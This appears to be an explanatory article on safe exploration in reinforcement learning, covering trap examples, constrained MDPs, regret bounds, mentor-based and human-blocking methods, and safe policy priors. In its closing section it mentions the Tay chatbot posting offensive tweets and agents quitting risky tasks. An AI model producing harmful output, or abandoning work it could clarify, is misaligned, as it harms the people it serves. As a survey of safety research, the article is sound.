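Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where each step brings a reward of 1, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where each step brings a reward of −1. The agent cannot observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two actions. It can also refuse to choose and wait where it is, for a reward of 0 per step.

There are two possible worlds. In world A, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In world B, the two actions are swapped. Let p₁ be the probability that the agent tries action 1 first, and p₂ the probability that it tries action 2 first. Until it tries one of them, the agent sees the same state and a reward of 0 in both worlds, so neither p₁ nor p₂ depends on which world the agent is in.

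The agent ends up in Hell with probability p₂ in world A and p₁ in world B. If it is certain to try one of the two actions eventually, p₁ + p₂ = 1, so at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes both exactly 1/2, and no other rule that eventually tries an action does better in its worse world. An agent that never tries either action stays out of Hell, but its reward is 0 forever.

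Trying an action only occasionally doesn't solve the problem either. The agent's probability of reaching Heaven in world A is p₁, which is also its probability of ending up in Hell in world B. If it must keep the risk of Hell below 5% in both worlds, it has less than a 5% chance of reaching Heaven in either.

A prior belief changes the average outcome but not the worst case. An agent that considers world A nine times as likely as world B will choose action 1 and expect a 90% chance of being right, but it is certain to fail if it is in world B. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has the same weakness because its guarantee is an average over its initial belief.

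### How a map and a measurement help

If Hell is a place with no exit, an agent that knows the graph can see this in advance and tell world A from world B before it moves. If Hell is an unsafe state, the agent also needs a safety function q that it can measure from where it is.

Suppose the two actions lead to states s₁ and s₂, each one unit from the agent's current state, with h = 0 and L = 0.5. If the lower bound on q at the current state is 0.6, both destinations have a q of at least 0.1, so both are safe. If the lower bound is only 0.2, either could be unsafe, and the agent must take a reading somewhere else. Another safe state might lie 0.6 units from s₁ and 1.5 units from s₂. If the lower bound there is 0.5, the agent can certify s₁ without trying either action, because 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, but it can't certify s₂.

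If the agent cannot certify s₁ or s₂ from any safe state, it stays away from both, as in the original problem, and may miss Heaven. SafeMDP's guarantee allows this. It compares the agent only with what it could have certified from its seed, and this more modest goal is part of the solution.

Without a map or a measurable q, the agent needs other help. Plaut and colleagues sort researchers' assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge, or somebody outside helps it.

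### If every mistake can be undone

The most common assumption is that the agent can make up for any error. One way to ensure this is to reset the agent to its starting point after each episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can then try action 1 in the first episode and, if it turns out badly, choose action 2 in every later one. In that case it loses only one episode's reward, however many episodes follow.

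Another way is to rule out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, as a rover can if all its safe moves are reversible. This is reasonable for a video game or a laboratory robot that somebody can pick up and put back, but a rover on Mars can get trapped.

A third version changes how the agent is judged. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating general learning agents, explains a standard called asymptotic optimality. This standard compares the agent, in the limit of infinite time, with the best policy from its current situation. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal.

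*AIXIjs* notes that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can meet such a standard only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general result for the strong form of asymptotic optimality. The agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated. The theorem excludes environments that give the agent nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that knew it was in one could stop exploring.

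Plaut and colleagues instead measure regret by running the agent and a reference policy separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that enters Hell while the reference policy enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1 after T steps, almost the largest possible. Because this regret includes the loss from entering the trap, an agent can keep it low only if it knows something beforehand or gets help.

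### A policy known to be safe

A constrained MDP has costs as well as rewards, for example a cost of 1 for a crash, and limits the expected total cost per episode. The agent typically doesn't know the transition probabilities but does know one safe policy, which may yield very little reward. It can follow this policy from the first episode and depart from it as it learns.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an algorithm that chooses between the known policy and a new one at random at the start of each episode. Let α be the limit on expected cost, β an upper bound for the known policy, and w an upper bound for the new one. If w is above α, the agent follows the known policy with probability

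λ = (w − α) / (w − β).

Suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is a 5% chance of a crash per episode, and the known policy crashes at most 1% of the time. The agent can't yet rule out that the new policy always crashes, so w = 1 and λ is about 96%. It tries the new policy in the remaining 4% of episodes. Even if the new policy always crashes, the overall chance of a crash is at most 5%.

This agent achieves "zero violation" in the constrained MDP's sense, which means that its expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It may still try a policy that is certain to wreck the rover, as long as it does so rarely enough. If each episode has a 5% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 episodes is 99.4%. SafeMDP instead requires every state on the way to be safe.

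The price of learning depends on how much slack the known policy has. In this example the slack is d = α − β, or four percentage points. Another policy may have more, and ρ is the largest slack that any policy could achieve. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm first looks for a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, while keeping to the limit, and then uses it as the new fallback. Its regret against the best policy that satisfies the constraints grows like

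√T / ρ + 1 / (dρ),

where T is now the number of episodes. They also prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and there are a million episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP, the new bound is 2,200. The previous bound for this setting grew like √T/d², which gives 10 million and is useless. A sharper analysis of the older algorithm in the same paper lowers it to 100,000. A known policy that barely meets the limit is therefore less of a handicap than earlier theory suggested, because the agent needs it only until it finds a better one.

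*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list, as long as the model is linear in a set of known features. Its algorithm also falls back on a known safe policy in some episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) allows some violations but keeps their total almost constant by adding a safety margin that shrinks over time. In that total, caution in one episode doesn't offset violations in another. In exchange, regret grows like T^(5/6), reaching 100,000 instead of 1,000 after a million episodes, again ignoring constants.

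### A limit at every step

A limit at every step is closer to what the rover needs. Exceeding the limit at one step then counts as a violation even if the rest of the episode has low cost. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. All states are safe once the episode is over. At any earlier step, an action is safe if its average cost is within the limit and every possible next state is safe. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

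This is the same reasoning as in the return check for random transitions, except that the agent only has to stay safe until the next reset. In Safe Stochastic Explorer, the agent starts by treating an action as forbidden until it has certified it, whereas in the algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, the agent starts by treating every action as possibly safe until the data show that its cost is too high or that it leads to a state without a safe action.

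The agent can therefore start without a known safe policy, but it learns about some traps by falling into them. The total violation grows at most like the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes cause at most about ten times as much violation. Rare transitions are particularly difficult. If an action leads to a trap once in 1,000 attempts, the agent will probably use it hundreds of times before discovering the trap.

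Zuo and colleagues contrast their result with 2023 work by Shi and colleagues, whose agent avoids violations altogether. That agent must know which next states are possible after each action and must start with a safe part of the graph. Shinde and colleagues' drifting rover needs the same two things. When the limit applies at every step and no violations are allowed, the agent must again be given much of the map.

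Other work supplies the missing knowledge in a different form. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an earlier method that assumes the agent knows a safe action in every state, so the agent doesn't have to discover whether one exists. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, keep the state of a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics inside a safe region with high probability. Because the system is known to be linear, only the coefficients of its transition rule are unknown.

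The table compares how these results grow with the length of learning.

| Source | What the limit covers | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and Stradi | expected cost of each episode | √T | none |
| *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* | expected cost of each episode | √T | none |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | expected cost of each episode | T^(5/6) | almost constant |
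| Zuo and colleagues | average cost of each action | √T | √T |
| Schiffer and Janson | the state at every step | √T | none, with high probability |

### Somebody to ask

The third kind of help is a mentor. In the model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. In Heaven or Hell, the agent asks before its first move and avoids the wrong action without trying it. It starts with no knowledge of the environment, and nobody resets it.

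An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but learns nothing useful. The aim is for it to ask less and less often. On a finite map this is easy in principle, because the agent can ask once in each state, such as each of the 8,400 squares of SafeMDP's Mars terrain. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, reasoning that a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

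The agent therefore has to apply the mentor's advice to similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor recommended an action in state s′ and the agent takes it in state s, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those of the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′. They call this assumption local generalisation.

This is not enough by itself. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that in general an agent either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, "drive on if the slope is below x", with x unknown, is simple enough if chance has some influence on which states the agent meets, but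 too hard to learn if an adversary could pick every state exactly.

At each step, the algorithm works as follows.

1. A learning program that ignores catastrophes proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent looks for an earlier state in which the mentor chose the same action.
3. If the nearest such state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it.

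In familiar states, the agent also asks at random now and then, so that the learning program keeps improving.

Two numbers keep the risk small. In a familiar state, a wrong proposal adds a risk of at most Lε, because the mentor chose the same action close by. The number of wrong proposals is also limited, because the program learns from the answers. If the states have n dimensions and the agent expects to act for T steps, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of wrong proposals then grows roughly like T^(1/(2n+2)), so the total added risk over the whole run is about

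T^(−1/(n+1)) · T^(1/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2)).

This tends to zero as T grows. It is a stronger result than a falling average risk, which could still add up to certain disaster. One catastrophe can cost the agent the reward from all remaining steps, so the regret is at most about T times this risk:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps in which it asks a question shrinks. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets.

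The table shows how much the number of dimensions matters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Longer run needed to halve the share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

In a run of a million steps, the agent asks for help in a tenth of them with two dimensions and in more than half with ten. A longer run hardly lowers these fractions. The agent has to ask in each of the small regions needed to cover the space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Irreversible errors do not make this exponent worse. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that the agent can recover from every error.

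Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and must measure the distance between states perfectly. That distance must reflect danger, not just appearance. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots larger than 3 millimetres, an agent that compared X-rays by size alone would wrongly treat a spot of 3.1 millimetres as familiar. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected before the agent starts could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

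### A human who blocks mistakes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when a human helper leaves too early. A person watched an agent learn Atari video games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. A neural network trained to imitate these decisions then took over. The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves, such as shooting one's own defences in *Space Invaders*, and chose ones that a last-moment correction could prevent.

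In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. The agent still found situations that the network failed to recognise as dangerous. Unlike the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, the network had no rule for calling the human back when a situation was unfamiliar.

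The experiment also tested a simpler approach, which penalised agents heavily for catastrophes but didn't block them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were and had to cause more to relearn this. Saunders and colleagues calculate that their blocking method would take years of human time for some other Atari games, so it would be hard to use even where it works.

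### Policies in place of states

Most guarantees so far depend on small problems or heavy computation. Practical methods for robots and camera images use neural networks, and many are designed to limit average cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) finds that when safety requires zero cost, such methods either violate the constraint or achieve very little of the task.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, try to keep the logic of safe Bayesian optimisation while scaling it up. Their agent starts with a set of policies that it knows to be safe and learns the unknown dynamics with a statistical model. In the theoretical version, a new policy joins the safe set if

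highest plausible cost of a known safe policy + distance to the new policy ≤ limit.

This is SafeOpt's certification rule applied to policies instead of states. The distance measures how much the total cost could change if the agent switched policies. ActSafe first enlarges the safe set by running the safe policies that lead to the most uncertain parts of the model, and then maximises reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The bound on that number is very large because it contains the sixth power of the episode length. For episodes of 100 steps and an accuracy of 0.1, the length and accuracy alone contribute a factor of 10¹⁴.

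In practice, ActSafe learned much faster. With Gaussian processes, it explored two standard control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty and a method that explored without regard to safety both incurred costs. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

For the harder case of camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. An untrained network can't tell which actions are safe, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than other methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, but it did not avoid violations completely. The unsafe first phase may be acceptable under supervision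 in a laboratory, but safe exploration is supposed to avoid such a phase.

### Switching back in time

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces this first phase with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent follow a new policy as long as it can still switch back to the cautious one. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy instead.

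Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent's cost so far is 10. If the proposed action and the cautious policy after it would add at most 12, the agent goes ahead. If they could add 17, it switches to the cautious policy immediately. This policy serves the same purpose as the return path on a known graph, except that it limits the expected cost and does not have to lead back to any particular place.

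The agent also practises in its learned model of the environment. A practice run ends where the agent would have to switch in reality, and the agent receives only the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to earn from there. It therefore learns policies that do better without needing to switch.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that the average regret tends to zero. They make a strong assumption about the cautious policy. From every state, including those it would never visit itself, its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. An engineer might be able to test the cautious policy on its usual routes, but that would not show how well it rescues an agent that has left those routes.

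SOOPER's tests on larger problems are more convincing than ActSafe's. In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from the test's. SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout learning in all five and performed at least as well as the other methods that did. It also stayed within the limits in a task with camera images and in one where the cautious policy came from two million recorded transitions. In most of these tests, the researchers estimated the cost as an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could still have exceeded the limit.

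Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met its cost constraint throughout. This is good evidence that a rough simulator can provide enough prior knowledge to learn on real hardware. But somebody put the car back at the start after each run. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the probability of entering particular states as open problems, and a Mars rover would need both.

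### Software agents that act through tools

Software agents, such as language models that send messages or change files, meet few of these assumptions. Nobody can give them a complete list of states if, as Plaut and colleagues argue, a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice. They also lack a reliable measure of distance between states, which would require them to recognise every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. There is no obvious way to measure safety either. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that people can observe whether a catastrophe has happened, and sometimes a near miss, but not how likely it was. An agent may also be unable to return to a safe state. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was shut down only after it had posted thousands of offensive tweets. The assumption that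 software agents meet best is that they can ask a person for help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a simpler option, letting language-model agents quit a task that seems risky or unclear, and finds that it makes them substantially safer and almost as helpful. The tests used only one benchmark, ToolEmu, in which the tools are simulated, and the paper suggests that a better agent would ask a clarifying question before giving up.
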